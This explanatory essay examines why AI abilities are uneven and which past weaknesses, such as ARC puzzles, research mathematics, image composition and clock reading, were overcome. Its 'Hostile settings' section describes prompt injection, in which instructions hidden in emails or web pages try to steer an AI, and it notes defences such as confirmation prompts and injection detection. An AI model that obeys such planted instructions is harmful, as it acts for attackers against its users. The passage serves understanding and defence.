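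Long tasks are expensive to practise even in a perfect copy of a website. Steel.dev gives an estimated cost of $3,870 for one run of Claude Opus 4.7 through all 108 tasks, or about $36 per task. At that price, a training step that needs eight attempts at one task would cost nearly $300. Dwarkesh may be right that practice is the obstacle, but much of the cost of practising long tasks is computation, which developers can buy.

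### Context that nobody wrote down

Programming also has the advantage that a developer can paste an entire project into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once. Toner contrasts this with the work of a colleague who manages her research centre's finances at Georgetown University. The colleague uses several awkward websites, with guidance spread over many documents, some out of date. She has to know whom to ask for an exception, and whether to email, call or message them. She also needs to stay on good terms with them so that they will help.

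Longer context windows will help with the part of this knowledge that is written down. Dwarkesh says a model might eventually take in everything a new employee learns in the first six months. But nobody has recorded details such as which administrator answers the phone. To learn those, an AI would need access to the organisation's systems and people, and a way to remember what it learned. Toner adds that a system built for Georgetown would probably have to start again at the next university.

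The best current models still struggle with real office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. One plausible reason is that the models lacked context, but there could be many others.

### Hostile settings

Unlike an AI that analyses data for a research team, an AI that reads a company's incoming email receives some messages from people who want it to fail. They may use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email or web page in the hope that the AI will follow them. Training against known attacks makes a model harder to fool, but attackers can look for new ones. The AI also has to be more reliable, because an assistant that handles 99% of emails correctly may still be unusable if an attacker can work out how to write the kind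 it gets wrong.

General progress has not reliably made models less vulnerable to attacks during agentic work. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be about as vulnerable to these attacks as Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Yet Mythos 5 scored 59.0% on a difficult academic exam, compared with 49.8% for Opus 4.8, according to R&D World. This is one comparison between closely related models, so it shows only that exam performance can improve without better resistance to attacks.

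Developers can also limit the damage without making the model harder to fool. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes two optional safeguards, one that asks the user to confirm sensitive actions and one that stops the task when it detects an injection. The first makes the system safer by giving some of the work back to the user.

### Physical work and Moravec's paradox

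Physical work combines several of these problems. Robots move in real time, break things and wear out, so practice is slow. Much of the skill has never been put into words. Toner's husband is a chemist who builds parts for his own equipment. She doubts that an AI without decades of hands-on experience could advise him as well as a senior colleague does, even over a video call. Chemistry that consists of mixing powders and measuring the result is much easier to automate, and some laboratories have already automated it.

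The roboticist Hans Moravec offered an evolutionary explanation for this pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people are still rather bad at it. Seeing and walking feel easy because we don't notice most of the work involved, so we underestimate how hard it is to build machines that can do them.

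This fits language models fairly well. They learned to write essays and prove theorems, both recent human skills, before they could fold a shirt. It also explains why we are bad at judging which tasks will be hard for them. But the evolutionary age of an ability only roughly predicts when AI will acquire it. Bookkeeping is only a few thousand years old and current models are still unreliable at it, whereas recognising a dog in a photograph relies on ancient abilities and computers learned to do it years ago. For both dog photographs and theorems, developers had millions of examples to train on. Moravec was writing when programmers mostly had to spell out a skill step by step, and nobody can spell out how they see. A model that learns from examples doesn't need those steps, so the supply of examples and practice now matters more than the age of the skill.

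Recent robot results suggest that AI's lag in physical tasks can shrink quickly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's claim that the model also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots, and that it improved even on robot tasks it was never explicitly trained for. If so, Moravec's paradox may describe a delay more than a barrier. But these are Anthropic's own figures, and a simulation leaves out physical problems such as worn hardware and broken objects. Training on related tasks could also explain much of the gain.

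### Gaps that arise by chance

Abilities could be uneven even if none of these obstacles existed. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, imagines all tasks arranged along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number. The AI has the correct answers at points scattered at random along the line and has to estimate the rest. The density of these points, λ, is their average number per unit of length.

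Gans assumes that the correct answer wanders randomly along the line, so that the difference between the answers to two tasks has a variance equal to the distance between them. This is called Brownian motion. For a task between two known points, the AI's best estimate lies on the straight line joining their answers. If the known points are X apart and the task is a distance d from the left one, the expected squared error is

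$$\sigma^2 = \frac{d\,(X-d)}{X}$$

The error is zero at both known points, rises to X/4 in the middle of the gap, and averages X/6 across the gap.

A randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, simply because long gaps take up more of the line. If gaps of 2 and 8 alternate, the average gap is 5, but 80% of tasks fall in the long gaps, so the average task is in a gap of 6.8. When the known points are scattered at random, the average gap is 1/λ and the average task is in a gap twice as long, 2/λ. Dividing by 6 gives the average error over all tasks:

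$$\frac{1}{6}\cdot\frac{2}{\lambda}=\frac{1}{3\lambda}$$

Doubling λ therefore halves the average error. But the standard deviation of the gap lengths equals their average, 1/λ, so both halve and the gaps stay just as uneven relative to their average. The alternating gaps show the same thing.

| | Original density | Double density |
|---|---|---|
| Length of short and long gaps | 2 and 8 | 1 and 4 |
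| Average error in short gaps | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Average error in long gaps | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Average error over all tasks | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Error in long gaps divided by error in short gaps | 4 | 4 |

Gans takes this to explain why surprising failures persist while average scores improve. Errors do stay just as uneven relative to the average, but the model also implies that more tasks will meet any fixed standard as known points are added. Doubling the density of points halves the difference in error between long and short gaps, along with the average error, and Gans proves that adding points never increases the error on any task. If the points are random, the average gap is 5 and a user can't tolerate gaps longer than 8, Gans's formula implies that 52% of tasks fall in gaps that are too long. Doubling the density reduces that to 17%, and doubling it again reduces it to about 1%.

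The algebra is correct, so the conclusions depend on the assumptions. The error halves exactly because the relationship between tasks and answers is modelled as Brownian motion, and a smoother relationship would make the error fall faster. The unevenness stays constant mainly because scaling up is assumed to shrink every gap by the same proportion. The guarantee that no task gets worse holds only if new knowledge never damages old knowledge, but in experiments, training on mathematics has sometimes made a model worse at science.

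Equal shrinkage is the least realistic of these assumptions. If developers can easily add known points in programming but not in bookkeeping, the short gaps will shrink while the long ones stay the same length. Adding a point in the middle of each short gap in the table, and none in the long ones, would raise the ratio in the bottom row from 4 to 8. Gans acknowledges that real coverage is uneven and that this would produce hard regions that persist as models grow. He doesn't test the model on real AI systems, so we don't know how much of the unevenness in their abilities is due to chance.

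### Unequal shares of training

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) trace uneven abilities to the training process. Each training step helps some abilities more than others. Shu and Wei calculate each ability's share of a step's total effect and add up these shares over training. Because training is limited, a larger share for programming leaves less for other abilities, unless they overlap with programming enough to benefit too. Abilities that contribute little to the training objective get small shares and stay weak until developers add an objective that rewards them.

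This is a plausible description of neglect, and it predicts that a larger model trained on the same narrow objective will improve but stay uneven. So far there is very little evidence for it. Shu and Wei offer proofs, five predictions and a simple example with two abilities, but no experiments. The main proof also assumes that an ability improves roughly in proportion to its share of training, so its conclusion that unequal shares lead to unequal improvement is unsurprising.

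Their measure of jaggedness is also a problem for forecasting, because it compares how much abilities gain and ignores where they started. If a model scores 80 on one ability and 20 on another, and both gain 10 points, the measured jaggedness is zero even though the gap is still 60. If the weaker ability instead gains 50 points and the stronger one 10, the gap shrinks to 20, but the measured jaggedness is above zero.

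### What more computation can fix

Some of these causes should weaken as developers spend more on computation, while others require something that computation can't directly supply.

| Cause | What more computation would do | What else developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Chance gaps in knowledge | Shrink them, if coverage grows everywhere | Data for neglected areas |
| Long tasks in simulated software | Pay for more practice | Realistic copies of the software |
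| Results that are hard to check | Little without a good way to score them | New training methods or human ratings |
| Unwritten context | Pay for longer context windows | Access to organisations, and lasting memory |
| Hostile settings | Pay for practice against known attacks | Defences that also work against new attacks |
| Physical work | Pay for more simulated practice | Robots and data from the real world |

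The right-hand column can change as AI improves. Dwarkesh expects computer use to advance rapidly once models can build accurate copies of applications themselves, because developers could then use computation to produce the practice environments too. In that case, progress in programming would help fix a weakness in computer use by making that skill cheaper to train.

According to Dwarkesh, AI developers are making a larger bet that enough practice on millions of checkable tasks will give models a general ability to handle unfamiliar ones. He considers this an open question, but sees a hint against it in a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when it has to use long ones. Dwarkesh admits that he may be reading too much into this. If the bet fails, models will need to learn far more from each real attempt, because some events,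 such as an election, can't be repeated a thousand times for practice, however much computing power a company has.

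## What happened to weaknesses that earlier systems had?

Many people expect AI's current weaknesses to disappear because so many earlier ones have. Gusev and Bernal Neira make this argument by citing old limitations that later systems don't have. We can test it by following weaknesses from the time researchers pointed them out, as in the table of six well-known ones. The three sets of ARC-AGI puzzles come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, and Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath.

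| Weakness | Named | Early score | Later score | Time taken | What probably changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 2019 | About 20% (2020) | 85% (December 2024) | 5 years | Models that reason before answering |
| Harder grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | March 2025 | 24% (2025 contest) | 84.6% (February 2026) | 11 months | Better reasoning, practice on similar puzzles |
| Games without instructions (ARC-AGI-3) | March 2026 | 0.50% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (September 2026) | 5 months | Newer models, harnesses with better memory |
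| Research mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months | Newer models, heavy training in mathematics |
| Pictures that combine several described elements | June 2022 | 0 of 5 prompts | 5 of 5 prompts (June 2025) | 3 years | New image models |
| Reading analogue clocks | February 2025 | No comparable score | 50.6% (by spring 2026), against about 90% for people | Still open at that point | Extra training helped only with familiar clock styles |

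The last column is partly guesswork, because developers rarely disclose what they changed between models. Five of the six scores rose greatly, but a higher score doesn't always mean a model has gained the ability the test was meant to measure. The ARC puzzles show this difference best, because the same organisation has built three tests of roughly the same ability.

### Three generations of ARC puzzles

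Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that 913 teams entered the first contest, in 2020. The winning program tried combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20% of the puzzles.

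Over the next four years, developers trained ever larger language models, which improved on most benchmarks but made little progress on this one. According to the foundation, even the base models of March 2026, which answer without reasoning first, did badly on it. Scores rose sharply when OpenAI built models that reason at length before they answer, and *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026) dates the first score of 85% to December 2024. The weakness persisted through years of steady progress in pretraining until a new method quickly removed it. A forecaster who extended the trend in model size in 2022 would have correctly predicted that the weakness would go, but for the wrong reason, and the trend wouldn't have helped them guess the date.

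ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, consists of puzzles whose rules take several steps to work out. People need about five minutes per puzzle. The winner of that year's contest scored 24%, but *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that entrants had limited resources, and the winning model had only 4 billion parameters. Among frontier models, which had no such limit, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% in February 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

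The foundation suspects that some of this came from practice on very similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times. There is some evidence that Gemini 3 had at least seen ARC material. The foundation's test gave it grids of plain numbers and never mentioned ARC, but in its reasoning the model matched the numbers to the right colours, such as 3 to green. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much that familiarity added to its score.

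ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, a month after Gemini's 84.6%. Like the earlier versions, it tests how efficiently a system can learn something unfamiliar, but it uses small games instead of fixed puzzles. The player gets a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, a few controls and no instructions, and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan a way to win. The best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two newer models scored 0.43% and 0.18% that spring. If frontier models had acquired a general ability to learn unfamiliar things, they should have managed at least some of these games.

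The drop from 84.6% to 0.50% exaggerates the difference, though, because the two scores measure different things. ARC-AGI-3 gives credit for completing levels in few actions compared with people. The foundation says that people can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The games also require exploration and memory, which the earlier puzzles did not.

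The official harness made it harder for GPT-5.6 Sol to remember earlier parts of a game. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time with only brief notes to help. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the long history instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

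| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness, unpublished games | Harness with more memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 100% (public games) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% (unpublished games) |

The 100% for Claude Opus 5 comes from NVIDIA, which ran the model inside its own agent system. NVIDIA cautions that this wasn't a controlled comparison, since the reasoning setting and much else differed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides better evidence, because the foundation itself ran the same model in two harnesses. Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none" in the harness that preserved its memory, but 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. For this model, retaining what it had already worked out mattered far more than increasing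 its reasoning effort.

Even so, most of the progress can't be due to the harness. With the standard harness, the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in just over five months, and GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 70.3%. The Decoder reports that the foundation attributed Claude Opus 5's jump to better reasoning.

### Did the models close the test or the ability?

The March results show that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 was poor evidence of success on the next version. The September results are harder to interpret, but Astra's performance looks like real learning. Developers can't see the games behind the official scores, and the foundation tries to make each game different from the others, so Astra can't simply have memorised the answers. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and it invented a compact notation for each game to record the rules and its plans.

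But outsiders don't know how many similar games OpenAI trained Astra on. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real situations lack, and it does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. Other tests showed a much smaller change. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's broad index of intelligence, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index with a harder one the next day, so the tie may partly reflect the old test's limits. Still, if the leap on ARC-AGI-3 had come from a large rise in general ability, we would expect at least part of it to appear on a broad index.

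In a discussion under *Current Limitations of LLMs*, one commenter argues that once a test becomes important to forecasters, AI developers work on it until scores on it no longer reflect other abilities. The author replies that if a year of attention is enough to fix any weakness, that is important in itself. Both could be right, because a score that developers have worked to raise may be poor evidence of other abilities but good evidence of how fast developers can fix a weakness once they have a test for it. The ARC puzzles suggest that they are getting faster. The first version lasted five years, the second about eleven months and the third about five months.

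### Research mathematics

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath's Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The two scores are slightly hard to compare because Epoch AI had to fix errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and a correct answer to a faulty problem could be marked wrong. But even if every faulty problem had been impossible to solve as written, a strong model could still have scored far above 5%, so most of the improvement must be real.

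Models have become much better at research mathematics as well as at FrontierMath. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks, and an Anthropic mathematician has since announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he produced with Claude. Knowing the style of FrontierMath's questions wouldn't help much with either problem. Mathematics is where we would most expect a weakness to be overcome, because it is so easy to train.

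### A bet about foxes and lipstick

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but when asked to put the lipstick on the fox, it often put it on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing ability compositionality, which here means combining the parts of a picture as the description specifies. The blogger Scott Alexander expected such problems to disappear after "a few months of future research". A reader called Vitor replied that really solving this one seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI.

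Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of their $100 bet. On 1 June 2025, the best image model available would draw ten pictures for each of five prompts, including one for an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

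These terms were lenient enough that a model that usually failed could have won the bet. If a model drew each scene correctly only 10% of the time, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%, and its chance of succeeding on three or more of the five prompts would be about 77%.

In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory based on pictures from Google's Imagen, but readers objected that several were wrong. Edwin Chen, who runs the data company Surge AI, had his staff judge the pictures. They accepted the cat, but rejected a llama with no clear bell on its tail and a farmer whose red basketball was more orange than red. Alexander backed down and agreed to wait.

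| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander |

Gwern confirmed in 2025 that Alexander had won. GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first try, which was much better than the terms required.

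In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus called compositionality his touchstone for AI. Later, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, he conceded the bet but objected to Alexander's opening line, which described it as a bet that AI would "master" image compositionality. He asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. Marcus argued that prompts published in 2022 could have ended up in training data, and that developers can produce extra examples to patch any known problem. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

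Marcus's own tests suggest that memorised prompts weren't the whole explanation. He found GPT-4o "markedly better" than DALL-E 2, and it correctly drew a new scene of his own, a scientist at a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. But when Alexander asked for the lipstick-wearing fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven that had a key in its mouth, the model got some of it wrong. It seems fair to conclude that models had learned to combine a few elements reliably but still failed on longer or stranger descriptions.

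Image generators can probably handle more elements in a picture now. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a police car chases a pelican on a bicycle, an astronaut rides the pelican and a horse rides the astronaut. This is only one picture, and people tend to share the good ones.

Drawing objects to an exact measurement is also a different skill from placing them correctly. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four openly available models could draw clocks showing particular times. Fewer than 1% of the clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the right position, and many showed ten past ten, the usual time in advertisements. After the researchers trained one of the models on the angles themselves, between 63% and 78% of its clocks were correct,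 depending on who or what read them. The four models are older than ChatGPT Images 2.0, so these results aren't evidence about the best systems, but they do show that a model can draw clocks very well and still almost never show the requested time until someone trains it to.

### Reading a clock

Models have had trouble reading clocks too. *Lost in Time* (2025) tested seven models on 62 pictures of clocks that February. Researchers later used ClockBench, which has 180 clock designs and 720 questions. Gemini Deep Think scored about 50% on ClockBench, and VentureBeat gives 50.6% for another leading model.

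Fu, González and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* that models struggle to read clocks because their training sets contain too few pictures of clocks at different times. If so, adding more pictures should help. VentureBeat describes an attempt to do this with 5,000 computer-generated clocks. The models got better at reading the styles they were trained on, but not clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. Someone who tested them only on the familiar styles would have concluded that the weakness was being overcome, even though the models still couldn't read many ordinary clocks.

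Models have probably become better at reading clocks since then. For a November 2026 study, Güzelant and colleagues used GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, chosen for their ClockBench results, to read thousands of generated clocks. But because such models are unreliable at precise geometry, the researchers checked the readings with a specialised clock-reading program and human volunteers. So this weakness, which looks trivial next to research mathematics, remained after the FrontierMath gap had closed.

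### How well did people forecast this?

Both sides of the image bet misjudged how long the weakness would last. Vitor expected it to last until something close to human-level AI arrived, but it lasted about three years. Alexander correctly predicted that it would be overcome, but he first guessed that this would take a few months. Other forecasters were also too optimistic. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% that a model would satisfy Chen during 2023, and none did. Alexander reports that users of prediction markets had put the probability at 62%. These two forecasts shouldn't count as independent evidence, because they concern the same event and many of the forecasters had probably read the same posts.

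The best forecast came from Chen, who had just measured the weakness. After DALL-E 3 failed, he wrote in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that he was still confident a model would win by 2025. He knew which details the model kept getting wrong and that it was only one prompt short of winning. He also asked how well the bet measured a model's understanding of images, the point on which Marcus and Alexander later disagreed.

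Experts have also underestimated how soon a weakness would disappear. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, its designers expected AI to keep needing more actions than people to learn a new game, even when it could win. Within six months, Astra needed about half as many actions per level as people did. The designers noticed that recent models either don't understand a game at all or understand it and play about as efficiently as a person. A forecast that wasted actions would decline gradually would have been badly wrong.

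These cases are too few to show whether people are generally too optimistic or too pessimistic about weaknesses. Forecasts of whether a weakness would be overcome have held up better than forecasts of when. That doesn't help much with the unsolved cases, because a permanent weakness looks the same today as one that will last another ten years.

### Effort goes where the system is stuck

Mollick's *The Shape of AI*, published in One Useful Thing, has a good explanation for why so many famous weaknesses were overcome. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied how electrical systems developed. Hughes noticed that a single problem often held back a whole system. Engineers then concentrated on that problem, and when they solved it, everything that depended on it advanced at once.

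Mollick thinks AI companies behave in much the same way. Models became much better at mathematics once it was an obvious barrier. Models could also plan a good presentation, but image generation was too weak to draw the slides, so they had to write code to produce them. Presentations improved suddenly when Google's Nano Banana Pro could draw an entire slide with readable text.

A small weakness can hold a system back. Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1 reproduced twelve systematic reviews of medical research in two days, work that would normally take about twelve person-years. But the system couldn't email researchers to ask for unpublished data, as human reviewers do. This caused less than 1% of its errors, yet it meant a person still had to be involved. If giving the model an email account would fix a problem of this size, some developer will very probably do it.

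If Mollick is right, a steady rise in some other ability matters mainly because it leaves the weakness as the only obstacle. A forecaster should then ask whether the weakness is blocking something that developers badly want. Even if it is, that doesn't settle whether the weakness will be overcome. Mollick's own example, lasting memory, had barely improved when he wrote, although many AI companies were working on it.

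### Which weaknesses get counted

Famous weaknesses get more effort, so if effort helps fix weaknesses, a list of famous ones will overstate how often weaknesses in general get fixed. Suppose that AI systems have 20 famous weaknesses and 80 obscure ones, and that within three years developers fix 16 of each. The success rate is 80% for the famous group, 20% for the obscure group and 32% overall. Someone who remembers only the famous cases will give an obscure weakness an 80% chance of being fixed, which is four times the actual rate. The first table has the same bias, since each of its six weaknesses is there because many people wrote about it.

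Relying on benchmarks adds another bias. Benchmarks usually need tasks with a clear right answer that a program can score, and those are also the tasks on which developers can most easily use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. ARC puzzles and FrontierMath problems fit this description, but good judgement in running a company does not. So weaknesses that have a benchmark are generally easier to train away than those that don't, and a record made up of benchmark scores will leave out many of the hardest cases.

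The choice of tests can also make AI look worse than it is. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says every version of its benchmark aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". If designers discard every task that current models can do, the newest benchmark will show a large gap between humans and AI at launch, however capable the models have become. The foundation says openly that it is measuring a moving target. A sceptic who cites the latest low score is therefore also choosing cases. The gap that a sceptic would have cited in March 2026 mostly disappeared within six months.

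People also tend to leave out open cases when they estimate how long weaknesses last. Suppose that researchers name five weaknesses in the same year. Three close after one, two and three years, and the other two are still open after four. The closed cases lasted two years on average, and people are likely to remember that figure. But the average for all five is already at least 2.8 years, and it will keep rising while the last two stay open. The median, three years, is a safer figure because it doesn't depend on when those two close.

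A fairer record would start from a list of weaknesses written before the outcome was known, and would follow every item on it. *Current Limitations of LLMs* could serve as that list. In July 2026 it named reliability, long contexts, hostile inputs, repetitive writing, poor judgement, spatial reasoning and video. It called spatial reasoning one of the biggest gaps and cited GPT-5.6 Sol's score of under 10% on ARC-AGI-3. Two months later that score was badly out of date, and spatial reasoning is the item that people will remember as a weakness AI overcame. The list can test the argument from past weaknesses only if someone also checks the other six items.

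## Which weaknesses have lasted or grown while strengths improved?

Reliability comes first on that July 2026 list, and *Current Limitations of LLMs* calls it both the biggest obstacle and the one that has improved most clearly. An ability can improve every year and still be too weak to use. Other weaknesses have grown while strengths improved, and sometimes the same training seems to have caused both.

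### Why a 1% error rate matters

Suppose that an agent has to carry out 100 steps in a row. It gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. If the errors are independent, its chance of finishing the task is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, any error causes failure, and errors are independent. An agent that gets 99% of steps right finishes about 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right finishes about 90% of the time. On a test of single steps, they would score 99% and 99.9%. A benchmark of short tasks can therefore be nearly saturated while most of the improvement on long tasks is still to come.

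The calculation underestimates how often agents that check their own work will succeed. *Current Limitations of LLMs* points out that if a second pass catches nine mistakes in ten, it cuts an error rate of 10% to 1%, at twice the cost. In the 100-step task, the same checking would raise the chance of finishing from 37% to 90%. But a checker that is a copy of the same model may miss the same mistakes. If it can't detect half of them and catches nine in ten of the rest, the error rate only falls from 10% to 5.5%.

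### Half the time, or four times in five

For each model, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve that relates the chance of success to how long a task takes a skilled person. If t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

*Current Limitations of LLMs* gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos a 50% horizon of about 17 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. These figures imply a β of about 0.8, which is enough to calculate the other rows of this table. The last column assumes that horizons double every four months and the curve keeps its shape.

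| Success rate | Length of task | Doublings behind the 50% horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 hours | 0 | – |
| 80% | 3 hours | 2.5 | 10 months |
| 90% | 65 minutes | 4.0 | 16 months |
| 99% | 3 minutes | 8.3 | 33 months |

METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher success rates. If so, the length of task that models can do reliably is growing about as fast as the 50% horizon, but from a much lower level. The past three years roughly fit this. METR puts the 50% horizon of GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes. Three years later, the curve for Claude Mythos crosses 99% success at nearly the same task length.

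The figures at both ends of the table are uncertain. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are tidier than most office work, and METR has found that agents do worse when the task is messier or when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

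An agent with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks can still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company could assign people to the tasks that the agent always fails. The tasks with mixed results are harder to manage, because a successful trial doesn't show that the agent will succeed next time.

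### Do agents do the same thing twice?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, such as looking things up online and working with files, and 26 simulated airline customer service requests. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent how confident it was in its answer.

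| Property | What it means | How newer models compare with older ones |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar results on every attempt | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Success despite rewording, faulty tools or new formats | Modest improvement on rewording; most models already coped well with the rest |
| Predictability | Confidence that matches actual success | Better on average, but still poor at picking out failures on GAIA |
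| Safety | Few serious breaches of the rules | Clearly fewer breaches |

The overall reliability score, which excludes safety, improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on customer service and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so they vary more from one attempt to the next.

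Their definition of consistency may also contribute to this result. Consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed.

| Successes in five attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

An agent that fails every time has a perfect consistency score of 1. If its successor succeeds four times in five, consistency falls to 0.36, although the new agent is far more useful. Rabanser and colleagues chose this definition to separate reliability from capability. But it means that consistency can stay flat while users get what they asked for much more often, and that a weak model can score well by failing at the same tasks every time.

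The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and its newest models have successors. More recently, OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on questions about real spreadsheets and reports. According to IBTimes UK, it answered 62.5% of them correctly on all five attempts. Its average score on a single attempt must therefore be between 62.5% (if it answered each question either always or never correctly) and 91% (if it had the same chance on every question, since 0.91<sup>5</sup> is about 0.62). Even at 91%, someone who relied on the model for five such answers would get at least one wrong answer more than a third of the time.

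These results suggest that models keep getting more reliable on tasks of a given length but have made much less progress at behaving the same way each time.

### Thirty games without getting better

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that leading models, unlike most people who are bad at a new job, did not improve with practice. The finding came from an earlier round of the Earthborne Rangers test. The game uses mostly text, so poor vision couldn't explain the poor results. Models got the rulebook, a list of the cards and a map. In the longest series, they played 30 games and knew that only the last six would count, so they could use the first 24 to learn.

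GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not clearly improve over 30 games, and all achieved far fewer objectives than one experienced player, who achieved 20 out of 21. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those from a year before, but only because they started higher, so in Chollet's terms they had gained skill without becoming better at acquiring it.

Epoch AI found two main faults in how the models played, one of them tactical. A player's deck serves as health, time and resources, and "fatigue" removes cards from it. The in-game day ends when the deck runs out.

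| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Expert | 0.6 | About 15 |

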